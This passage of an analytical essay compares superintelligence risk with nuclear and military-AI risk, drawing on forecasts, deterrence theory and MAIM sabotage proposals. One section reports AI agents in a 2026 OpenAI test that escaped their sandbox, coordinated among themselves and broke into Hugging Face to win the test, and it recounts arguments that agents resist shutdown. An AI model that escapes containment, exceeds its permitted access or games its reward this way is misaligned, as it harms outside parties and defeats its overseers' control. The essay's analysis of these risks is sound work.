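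The premise about time gives people who hold this view a reason to work on superintelligence first, even if the two risks are of similar size. Suppose nuclear war is about equally likely in every year of this century, while how superintelligence turns out depends on choices that companies and governments make before 2030. Someone who spends the next four years on superintelligence before turning to nuclear weapons gives up four years of progress on nuclear risk. If they start with nuclear weapons instead, they might miss their only chance to influence superintelligence. This reasoning works only if the deadline is real. Military AI may also have a deadline of sorts, because armed forces are choosing their tools and habits now and will find them hard to change later.

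Estimates of how little time is left are guesswork. Yudkowsky and Soares think an American child born today is more likely to die from AI than to finish high school. They give no date, and a review in Lawfare notes that their book contains little forecasting of how quickly AI will advance. Torres lists predictions Yudkowsky made earlier in his career. In 1996 he expected machines to overtake humanity in 2021. He also predicted that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010, and that his own team would probably build a superintelligence in about 2008 or 2010. These misses are a good reason to distrust his timing, but a weaker reason to doubt that the danger is real, and no reason to doubt the judgement of researchers who never made those predictions.

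The premise about second chances comes from Yudkowsky's (2023) *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wrote that people have recovered from their mistakes with other challenges, but that nobody would survive a first failure with superhuman intelligence to learn from it. AI had taken more than 60 years to get from the first proposals to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making a superhuman system safe could easily take half that long.

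Governments have learned from nuclear near misses. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link and negotiated a partial ban on nuclear tests. Even a full nuclear war, terrible as it would be, would probably leave some people alive to learn from it. With superintelligence, people have to learn everything from weaker systems, and a method that controls a weak system may fail on one that can understand how the method works. How much people can learn beforehand therefore matters a great deal, and the events of 2026 gave both sides material for arguing about it.

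### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns general patterns from enormous amounts of data. In his resignation post of September 8, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He wrote, "No other human activity poses this level of danger," but didn't support the claim by comparing AI with nuclear weapons or anything else.

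In the post, which Hindustan Times quotes at length, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they felt they must get to superintelligence first because they didn't trust anyone else to be responsible. He wanted the American laboratories to agree on a slower pace and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

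Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic and leads its alignment research, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He also admitted that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave this admission as much prominence as the researcher's resignation. Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. He added that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*.

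Coxon gave an even shorter timetable. He told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and told WIRED that colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time", as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

These people have seen unreleased models and know how well the safety research is going, so their alarm deserves weight, but it is still opinion. Hubinger published no calculation behind his figure, and people who already feared superintelligence may have been more likely to join Anthropic's safety teams. The greater worry among senior staff might come from what they know, or from the most worried people staying longest. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be marketing before the two companies' expected stock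 market listings.

Anthropic expressed less alarm in its formal assessment in August. It rated as low both the risk that its models would exploit an organisation's systems on their own account and the risk of catastrophe from automated AI research. But the company was "less confident" than before and saw early signs that progress might be accelerating. The assessment is compatible with what Hubinger wrote, because he fears a future system that improves itself.

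Common Dreams (2026) reports that when the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton whether 10 percent was unreasonably high, he said that it was not and that nobody knows how to estimate the risk reliably. If he is right, Hubinger's figure is hard to dismiss, but an estimate of 1 percent would be just as hard to dismiss.

Three days after Coxon resigned, Jagannathan (2026), in *Why AI should worry us more than nukes*, cited him in arguing that AI is now a larger threat than the spread of nuclear weapons. Jagannathan, an Indian columnist, reasons that no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945 and that even a rogue state would probably do so only if it faced annihilation. This is weak support for ranking superintelligence higher, because superintelligence has not killed anyone either. The record since 1945 is also evidence about leaders who deliberately choose war, whereas the critics of military AI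 worry about leaders who are misled into it. Most of the harms that Jagannathan expects from AI, such as lost jobs, online crime and a stock market crash, have little to do with extinction.

### The agents that got out

In July 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test of AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task for hours with access to tools and accounts and little human supervision. The agents had to find security flaws in software, and OpenAI had disabled some of the usual safeguards. Common Dreams reports that about 1,200 agents set up an improvised message board and exchanged techniques. Without being told to, some then escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to gain an advantage on the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could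 kill all humans'* reports that the agents were loose on the open internet for several days. Jagannathan notes that Anthropic's models also left their testing areas and entered the live systems of three outside organisations.

People who rank superintelligence first think these events illustrate the first steps of their argument. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards success over many thousands of attempts. The writer in Common Dreams compares this to training a dog with treats. A dog that finds the drawer where the treats are kept can get the reward without doing what its trainer wants. The agents similarly pursued success by breaking into systems that belonged to someone else. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and the author of a standard AI textbook, has argued that a system pursuing any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because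 it can't reach the goal once it is off. On this view, the break-ins were minor only because the agents weren't very capable, and Coxon calls them "warning shots".

Critics such as Biddle and the ITWeb columnist see the agents as tools that malfunctioned after people gave them too much access. The OpenAI test helps their case, because OpenAI staff had asked the agents to look for security flaws and had turned safeguards off. The agents therefore did roughly the kind of work they were assigned, but in the wrong place. On this view, the remedy is ordinary engineering, such as tighter permissions and better isolation.

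Both sides accept that the agents followed the reward and that nobody intended the result, but they differ over what will happen as agents improve. If the critics are right, break-ins should become rarer once companies repair their test environments, even with more capable models. If Coxon is right, agents will keep finding new ways out, and the attempts will get harder to detect. The part of Russell's argument about shutting agents down has little support so far, because none of these accounts describes people trying to do so and failing.

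The incidents show that a laboratory can lose track of its own software for days, which is worrying on either reading. Karl Hans Bläsius, a computer scientist cited by Common Dreams, thinks the most serious risks come before superintelligence, as soon as people let existing systems make irreversible decisions. So the break-ins can also support putting military AI first.

### Yudkowsky's proposal of 2023

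Yudkowsky's *Time* article was a response to the pause letter, whose six-month halt he thought far too short. Yudkowsky asked for:

- an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries (he might have spared AI trained only on biology, but would have dropped this exception if it caused trouble);
- the closure of the large computer clusters that train the most powerful models, and a falling limit on the computing power anyone may use for training;
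- the tracking of every GPU sold, GPUs being the chips that do most of this work;
- a willingness to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by airstrike, even in a country outside the agreement;
- an explicit diplomatic position that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear states will run some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

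The refusal to exempt militaries from the moratorium is a counterexample to the complaint that AI safety researchers never count their own defence ministries among the dangers. However, like the halt Sanders proposed, the moratorium would have let intelligence analysts keep using the chatbots they already had.

The demand about nuclear war caused the most anger, and some people misread it. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted the world to threaten nuclear strikes on countries that wouldn't stop their research. He denied this in a reply reposted as *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*. He meant that countries should be ready to bomb a data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

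He also argued that announcing this policy in advance would be safer. If the allies believed that a Russian data centre might kill everyone, they would attack it whatever Russia threatened. A Russian government that expected them to back down might build it anyway, and the misunderstanding would lead to war. This is a reasonable point about deterrence, but an announcement would also give the owner a reason to hide the data centre or put air defences around it.

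#### Does it accept mass death?

Torres objects on ethical grounds that the proposal treats billions of deaths as acceptable. When a Twitter user asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent advanced AI, Yudkowsky answered, according to Truthdig, that there should be enough survivors "to form a viable reproductive population", with room to spare and a sustainable food supply. As long as that held, he said, humanity might still reach the stars one day. Torres cites an estimate that 3 billion people would survive a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and argues that someone with this outlook could regard such a war as a setback. In an interview with Taipei Times (2023), Torres said that a vision of near-infinite future value, combined with the belief that ends can justify means, was bound to be dangerous.

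Torres also doubts that Yudkowsky cares about the human species as such. Truthdig quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to bring about superintelligences that cared about one another and enjoyed life, though he added that this was not the choice people face. The quotation is damaging, but it isn't evidence of what other people who fear superintelligence believe. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* complains that Torres is rarely careful to separate what people believe from the premises behind their views.

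Yudkowsky answered the charge that his proposal was violent by arguing that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, and that an honest writer should state the harm a proposal could do so that others can argue it is too great. He called his proposal a horrible last resort and didn't expect anyone to adopt it.

A rough calculation shows that the ranking doesn't need the stars. Suppose that an airstrike on a data centre carries a 10 percent chance of a nuclear war that kills 5 billion of the world's 8 billion people. The expected loss from the strike is 500 million lives. If leaving the data centre alone carries a probability *p* of killing everyone, the strike has the lower expected loss when

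*p* × 8 billion > 500 million

which means when *p* is greater than about 6 percent. This counts only people alive today. Someone who also counts future generations would strike at a lower probability, and someone who puts the danger at 1 percent should leave the data centre alone, since the expected loss would then be 80 million.

Readers discussing *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded, arrived at much the same point. One, who thought the risk was about 1 percent, wrote that most people would call the proposal deranged at that level but support it at 50 percent. Another replied that 1 percent of 8 billion people was still 80 million, enough to justify decades of safety research. Both can be right, because research is a far smaller sacrifice than a nuclear war. In the article, however, Yudkowsky treated everyone's death as all but certain if training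 continued, and another reader objected that there is no argument rigorous enough to justify such certainty.

The calculation also assumes that the strike works. Yudkowsky cites as a precedent Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor, which he thinks probably kept Iraq from having nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. But Iraq couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons, and its weapons programme continued in secret after the raid. A strike that only delayed a data centre for a year or two would be much harder to justify at a 10 percent risk of nuclear war.

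Part of Torres's objection holds even if the calculation is favourable. Most of those who died would have had no say, and many people think it's wrong to gamble with others' lives whatever the expected total. But nuclear deterrence already involves that kind of gamble. NATO accepts some risk of nuclear war to protect its smallest members, and few people who defend this think of themselves as indifferent to mass death. Yudkowsky would run a larger risk, to prevent a danger that most governments don't yet believe in.

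### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Most people who put superintelligence first would not bomb a data centre. They are deciding what to study or where to donate, and many of them use a test that effective altruists developed for choosing between causes. Scale is how much good it would do to solve a problem. Neglectedness is how few resources already go to it, since the first million dollars usually achieves more than the hundredth. Tractability is how much of the problem extra resources would solve. Multiplied together, they give the good that an extra dollar does:

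(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The terms stand for scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. With invented numbers, a donor with $1 million might compare two risks as follows:

| | Larger risk | Smaller risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved by solving 1% of the problem | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
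| Share of the problem solved by 1% more resources | 0.02% | 0.05% |
| Increase in resources from $1 million | 0.1% | 1% |
| Lives saved by $1 million | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The smaller risk is the better choice here because fewer people are working on it and the same effort does more to reduce it. But if the larger risk threatens extinction and the donor counts future generations, its scale might rise a thousandfold and outweigh the other factors in the table. Many longtermists therefore choose between risks mainly by scale.

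Nuclear war scores fairly low on this version of the test. Some effective altruists argue that even a few thousand survivors could probably rebuild, preserving nearly all of humanity's future. Others doubt this because farming developed during an unusually stable climate, the Industrial Revolution happened only once, and survivors would have less coal and oil within easy reach. A small population might also recover so slowly that a supervolcano or asteroid wiped it out first. Even a rebuilt civilisation could be less democratic than ours or more tolerant of slavery. If these doubts are right, nuclear war is partly an existential risk, which greatly increases its scale.

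Governments, armed forces and arms-control institutes have worked on nuclear risk for decades, while research on controlling superintelligence is young. But parts of a field can still be neglected when the field as a whole gets a lot of attention. For example, specialists in feeding people after a loss of sunlight argue that their subject is more neglected than AI safety.

Low tractability may be the largest practical obstacle to working on AI in nuclear-armed militaries. A young programmer in California probably knows people at AI companies but nobody at US Strategic Command or in China's rocket force. Some effective altruists believe that experts already agree on what can be done about nuclear risk and that outsiders could add little. Specialists who look for nuclear projects to fund disagree and point to possibilities such as better crisis hotlines. Superintelligence has a tractability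 problem too, since Hubinger says nobody at his company has a plan for aligning it yet.

All of these judgements concern nuclear war in general, while the critics are asking about AI in the armed forces of nuclear states. That problem is smaller in scale than nuclear risk as a whole, but far fewer people work on it. The AI safety community is also unusually well suited to it, because its members already study how models invent facts and how people come to trust them. A donor who rejected nuclear disarmament on this test could still find it worthwhile to spend the next million dollars testing the chatbots that intelligence analysts use.

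## The view that the two dangers are one problem

Some researchers reject the choice between superintelligence and military AI because they think the two dangers share causes. Today's AI may already be making several kinds of catastrophe more likely. The race to build superintelligence could also start a nuclear war before anyone builds it.

### Today's AI as a risk factor

An existential risk factor might not destroy humanity's prospects by itself, but it makes such a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. A common example is a war between great powers, which could push them to use nuclear weapons or invent worse ones. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) proposed that AI that already existed or was clearly on its way could be a risk factor too.

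In one causal diagram, rivalry between states over AI leads to both dangers. If the rivalry turns military, a nuclear first strike becomes more likely. If the rivals are still cutting corners on safety when somebody builds a machine with human-level general intelligence, they may be unable to control it. AI can also weaken the response to other catastrophes. Social media algorithms polarise voters and spread falsehoods, which makes it harder for legislatures to agree, and an arms race diverts money and attention.

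A shared cause gives people worried about either danger a reason to cooperate on it, but it doesn't settle which danger should come first. Suppose an AI race raises the chance of nuclear war from 2 to 4 percent and the chance of losing control of a superintelligence from 3 to 6 percent. A treaty that ended the race would be worth signing whichever danger one ranked first. But the original risks of 2 and 3 percent would remain, and people would still disagree about which of those to work on.

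Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offered a hypothesis. They put no probabilities on their diagram and mostly left out ways AI might reduce risk. Later work has not filled these gaps. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood* (2023) outlines possible research on nuclear war and narrow AI, meaning AI with a limited range of abilities. Its author had done most of the reading in early 2022 and thought they were very unlikely to continue the work. SIPRI (2025) was still asking whether AI in conventional forces creates new nuclear risks, worsens old ones or changes how escalation works.

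### War during rapid AI progress

Cotton-Barratt's *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (2024) is about the link between the race to superintelligence and nuclear war. A takeoff is a period in which AI automates scientific research, so that all technology, including weapons, advances much faster.

Cotton-Barratt starts with a rough argument from ignorance. If we knew nothing about how a takeoff would affect the risk of nuclear war, we might think it equally likely to cut the risk tenfold or raise it tenfold. If the risk is now 0.5 percent a year, it would become either 0.05 percent or 5 percent, which average about 2.5 percent, or five times the present risk. This result depends on a guess that the two multiples are equally likely.

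His main argument draws on the political scientist James Fearon. Because war is wasteful, there should always be some deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon gave three reasons why rational governments might fight anyway: they can't trust each other's promises, they have secret information about their own strength, or they both want something that can't be divided.

A takeoff could make the problem of trust much worse. A country about to gain overwhelming weapons might sincerely promise not to use them, but nobody could punish it for breaking the promise once it had them. A weaker rival might therefore attack while it still could. Faster research would also give each side more secrets, and so more ways to misjudge the other.

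Cotton-Barratt distinguishes "fundamental instability", where no peaceful arrangement exists that everyone has an interest in keeping, from a "failure to navigate", where such an arrangement exists but leaders don't reach it. For example, leaders might misunderstand their position and hold out for better terms, or a dictator might expect AI to keep him in power however unpopular the war became. Cotton-Barratt thinks failures to navigate are probably easier to prevent. He recommends explaining the situation to leaders and reaching an early agreement on how to share the power that AI brings, because some governments won't be satisfied with a share of the wealth.

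A reader objected that campaigns to change people's beliefs had achieved little in pandemics. Cotton-Barratt replied that a pandemic response depends on how whole populations behave, whereas only a few people decide on nuclear war. Fewer people would therefore need to be persuaded, though they may be hard to reach.

Such a war may be most likely in Taiwan, which is central to AI chip production. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would worsen tensions and make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

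Cotton-Barratt doesn't know whether the biggest risk from AI is misaligned systems, permanent totalitarian rule or nuclear war. He thinks the world pays too little attention to misaligned AI and far too little to the other ways a takeoff could end in catastrophe.

### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

Much of the writing on this question is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. This is a lower bar than superintelligence. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the outcome of a race to AGI depends on whether AGI can disable a rival's nuclear weapons. If it can't, the country that wins the race won't dominate the world, though many people expect it to, because its rivals could still destroy it. They argue that the race is a grave danger to everyone, whoever wins,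 if AGI can disable those weapons.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts that superintelligent AI will use better sensors to find nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. Goldstein and Salib are unsure, because nuclear bombs are 1940s technology that doesn't need a computer network, and even superintelligent AI can't change how poorly the sound of a submarine's engine travels through churning seawater.

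A government might take dangerous precautions merely because it expected its nuclear weapons to become useless. It could let more officers order a launch, in case drones assassinated the president. It could build a version of the Soviet Dead Hand that fired unless somebody cancelled the launch at regular intervals. It could threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, since no missile defence could stop that. Goldstein and Salib warn that these measures would substantially raise the risk of an accidental or rogue launch.

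*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model to explain why fear might restrain nuclear states but not competitors in an AI race. Suppose a state is considering a nuclear first strike. Let π be the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, *V* the value of winning, *D* the damage from retaliation and *I* the cost of the attempt. The state breaks even when

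π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = 0

which means that winning must be worth at least

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) ÷ π

With invented values of 0.5 for π, 1 for *I* and 100 for *D*, winning must be worth at least 102 to justify starting a war. If retaliation would do ten times as much damage, the threshold rises to 1,002, so a more destructive nuclear war is less tempting to start.

In the model of the AI race, the severity of the catastrophe, *D*, does not affect a state's decision to hold back. If its rival loses control of a superintelligence, the state suffers the same catastrophe whether or not it held back, so a worse catastrophe gives it no extra reason to wait. This assumes that the rival will go ahead regardless. If one side's restraint made the other more likely to hold back, waiting would make both safer and *D* would affect the decision.

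### Mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that a threat of sabotage might provide the restraint that the AI race lacks. Its lead author directs the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. The strategy, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), is modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which neither side launches a nuclear attack because each expects to be destroyed in return.

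If the United States tries to build a superintelligence alone, China has reason to disable the project before it succeeds. The United States might lose control of the machine, which would endanger China along with everyone else, or it might keep control and may then be able to dominate China. The United States would have the same reasons to disable a Chinese project. Governments that understand this should be reluctant to try building one alone.

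Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because data centres are so hard to protect. Burying one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. Espionage: spies hack developers' phones and read their messages to find out which projects are dangerous.
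2. Covert sabotage: hackers or insiders tamper with the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model is disappointing. Training is unpredictable enough that the developers may blame bad luck.
3. Overt cyberattacks: the attacker deletes code, or visibly disrupts a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant.
4. Physical attacks: missiles or saboteurs destroy data centres or the power plants that supply them.
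5. Wider hostilities: the attacker hits many data centres at once or threatens targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect physical attacks to be unnecessary and propose ways to avoid them. Rivals would make clear in advance how they might respond, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a centre that only runs consumer services.

A missile strike sharply raises the danger of nuclear war. An American officer who sees a missile coming from China can't tell whether it is meant for a data centre or a military base. China's known intercontinental missiles, such as the DF-41, carry nuclear warheads, so the officer would have good reason to assume a nuclear attack. An overt cyberattack is less alarming, unless it disables a power plant that also supplies a base.

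*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also considers two nuclear steps, tactical strikes on AI infrastructure and an explosion high above the United States. The explosion's electromagnetic pulse could wreck electronics across much of the country and set AI back by years. It might also damage the communications the president would need to find out whether more weapons were coming. Delaney thinks China would start with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, leaving time to negotiate.

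He breaks the case for mutual sabotage into three claims and estimates the chance of each, assuming that the ones before it are true:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds a superintelligence | 70% |
| China then attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

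Multiplying the three estimates gives about a 25 percent chance that the scheme works as intended. The same estimates imply a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down, which could lead to war. Many of those cases, though, might involve only cyberattacks, with American companies carrying on. The estimates are one researcher's judgements.

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, rejects the comparison with mutual assured destruction. One difference is that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a country could add computing power to an AI project so gradually that its rivals never saw a clear moment to act. Iskander Rehman, in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, also doubts that the first superintelligence could be detected the way the first Soviet atomic test was, when filters on aircraft collected radioactive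 particles. A government might therefore attack a harmless project or notice a dangerous one too late. Delaney answers that vague limits can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make NATO shoot down one of its aircraft, and the uncertainty makes it more careful.

Sabotage could also make a superintelligence harder to control. Rehman warns that corrupted data might disable an advanced AI system's safeguards, and he is especially worried about systems connected to nuclear forces. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend corrupting data and models as a quiet alternative to missiles. Such an attack would help create the uncontrolled system the attacker feared if it damaged a model's safeguards more than its abilities.

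### Doubts about a decisive advantage

These scenarios depend on superintelligence, or at least AGI, giving its owner an overwhelming military advantage, or on governments believing that it will. Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that the advantage would be so large. Weisiger's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that even a perfect strategist must gamble. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 relied on a deception, and the Allies could have encircled the German army if their generals had understood the plan sooner. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to drones by developing jamming equipment and putting up nets. An AGI would have no reliable way into a computer cut off from outside networks, and a single surviving nuclear weapon could do intolerable damage.

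Even a country that won every battle might not get what it wanted. Weisiger points out that American military power didn't produce the governments Washington wanted in Afghanistan and Iraq. Opponents of "AGI realism", the view that the United States must win the AI race for the sake of security, argue that most wars are limited, so political will often matters more than technology. The war in Afghanistan cost the United States about $2.3 trillion, and the Taliban returned to power as the Americans left.

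Rehman expects AI to help countries hide their nuclear weapons as well as find them. Underwater drones could imitate a missile submarine, for example, and fake images could mislead a rival's satellites. He thinks AI will speed up and distort deterrence rather than end it. Uncertainty about where a rival's weapons are might encourage a country to build more of its own, but would also make a surprise attack less tempting.

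Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, goes much further. His *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at about zero. He argues that computers don't care about anything, so people will still have to supply the judgement that military decisions depend on. He worries about leaders who overestimate their AI and stumble into long wars, officers who can no longer think without it, and a financial crash when the boom ends. The near-zero estimate is hard to justify on the grounds that computers don't care. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need to care about anything to cause trouble, and a more capable machine might not either.

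If Weisiger and Rehman are right, a government that trusts its submarines has much less reason to bomb a data centre. But Weisiger accepts that pursuing military AI could still be destabilising if leaders believe exaggerated claims about it, and some seem to. AI Frontiers quotes Vladimir Putin's 2017 statement that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world", and notes that the Trump administration's security strategy says AI "will decide the future". The link between the two dangers would then depend on a mistaken belief, and teaching leaders what AI can't do might help more than slowing its development.

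The sceptics' argument is also mostly about states. Nuclear deterrence works on a government because it has cities to lose, but a superintelligence that had escaped human control might have nothing a missile could threaten. It could therefore endanger everyone even if no country could use a superintelligence to win a war. Both dangers would then be real but largely separate, which would weaken the argument for treating them as one problem.

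### Which remedies overlap?

Crisis hotlines are the clearest example of a measure that helps with both dangers. If OpenAI's escaped agents had broken into a Chinese military network instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have taken the break-in for an American attack. A direct line would have let American officials explain what had happened and help to stop the agents. For that to work, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in to those officials quickly.

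Incident reporting is therefore useful for both dangers, if it covers the armed forces. A law that applied only to AI companies would have missed the false report about the Chinese ship. Commanders also have reasons to keep their errors secret from rivals, so a confidential system might work better than a public one, though it would be harder for outsiders to check.

Tests for the two dangers overlap less than one might expect because, as Khlaaf and West argue, a general test of a model can't replace a test for a specific military use. Testing whether an enemy can mislead a model with false data is more useful against both dangers. A rule that people must have time to check the facts before an irreversible action is also more useful against both. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends that military systems leave time to verify information and deliberate, and the same rule could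 apply to an AI agent with access to a power grid.

Slower deployment would have to cover both the Pentagon and the companies. If companies stopped training new models, military analysts could still use the chatbots they have now. A delay at the Pentagon wouldn't stop companies from training more powerful models. Cotton-Barratt thinks a lasting slowdown in AI progress would reduce the risk of war, but worries that a temporary pause could increase it. Progress might become even more sudden if some states kept working in secret or everyone rushed to catch up afterwards. Enforcing a pause with airstrikes, as Yudkowsky proposed, carries its own nuclear risk.

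Other remedies conflict directly. Someone who fears a Chinese superintelligence might want the United States to build one first, but American success could tempt China to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American bid for a monopoly for this reason. Yet they also urge countries to adopt AI-enabled weapons and to integrate AI carefully into command and control, while warning that armed forces could become too dependent on automation to take back control. They argue that a force without AI would be outmatched. That may be true, but the same reasoning drives the arms race in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram.

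Computer security is another source of conflict. Delaney notes that supporters of mutual sabotage should not want AI companies to have the best possible protection, because a rival that can spy on a project and disrupt it with a cyberattack has less need to attack it with missiles. But weaker protection also makes it easier to steal a powerful model. People who would rather the United States won the race should want hardened data centres and a promise of severe retaliation.

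Some measures make sense on either view. Delaney lists research on verifying an agreement to limit AI, technical work on alignment, and closer government monitoring of AI companies. In AI Frontiers, Singer prioritises limits on hypersonic weapons, which would give leaders more time in a crisis. Such limits wouldn't make a superintelligence easier to control, but they might make a strike on a data centre less likely to end in nuclear war.

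Even warning people about superintelligence could have mixed effects. Delaney suggests that supporters of mutual sabotage should make China more aware of the risks of racing. A Chinese government that believed the warnings might slow its own work and agree to inspections, but it might also decide that it could not let an American project finish.

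## How the two risks compare in probability and severity

Forecasters have estimated the probability of nuclear war from any cause and of human extinction through AI. The critics are worried about a narrower risk, nuclear wars that would happen only because armed forces had used AI. None of the main surveys estimates that risk separately, so anyone who compares its probability with that of extinction through AI has to guess.

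### The main estimates

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known pair of estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a century at 1 in 10 from AI whose goals conflict with ours and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. These are his own judgements after reviewing the science, and he warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low.

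From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, ran a tournament for specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons and for superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions over a year or two. Participants worked in teams and could win money for persuading others and for guessing what others would predict. The tournament defined a "catastrophe" as the death of at least 10 percent of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years, and "extinction" as fewer than 5,000 people left. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist saw a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 9 percent and 1 percent.

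The institute's later work on nuclear war used a much lower threshold. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The typical participant spent nine hours on the surveys. The specialists' median was 5 percent, but a quarter answered 1 percent or less and another quarter 18.5 percent or more. A talk announced in Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025) repeated the survey's medians, which predate the American war with Iran and the incident with the Chinese ship.

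The largest survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, who questioned 2,778 people in late 2023. The median answer was a 5 percent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control over our future. Other respondents, asked how likely this was to happen because people couldn't control the AI, gave a median answer of 10 percent. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording must have influenced some answers, or the two groups differed by chance.

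| Who answered | Event | By | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 0.1% | 10% |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | At least 10% of people die | 2100 | 8% | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | At least 10% of people die | 2100 | 4% | 2% |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.55% | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.074% | 0.38% |
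| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of control | No date | – | 5% |
| Nuclear specialists, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths | 2045 | 5% | – |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths | 2045 | 1% | – |
| American public, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths | 2045 | 10% | – |

The superforecasters in the tournament thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill everyone. The specialists thought AI was more likely to cause either outcome, although different specialists assessed each risk, and only 12 specialized in nuclear weapons.

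The tournament also ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The tournament's AI figures are the best available for comparing the two risks on the same definitions, but they are four years old, and the field has changed enormously since then.

### Why specialists and superforecasters differ

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that specialists and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. This is true in percentage points, but the proportional gaps were similar. The specialists' estimated probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear weapons. Both groups also thought AI was roughly five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, so they disagreed much more about how dangerous the century is than about how the two risks compare.

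One reason may be who agreed to take part. About 42 percent of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Half of the specialists and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. A reader of the institute's announcement suspected that specialists willing to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers would be unusually open to strange ideas. That may be right, but specialists may also have good reasons to worry about a subject they know well.

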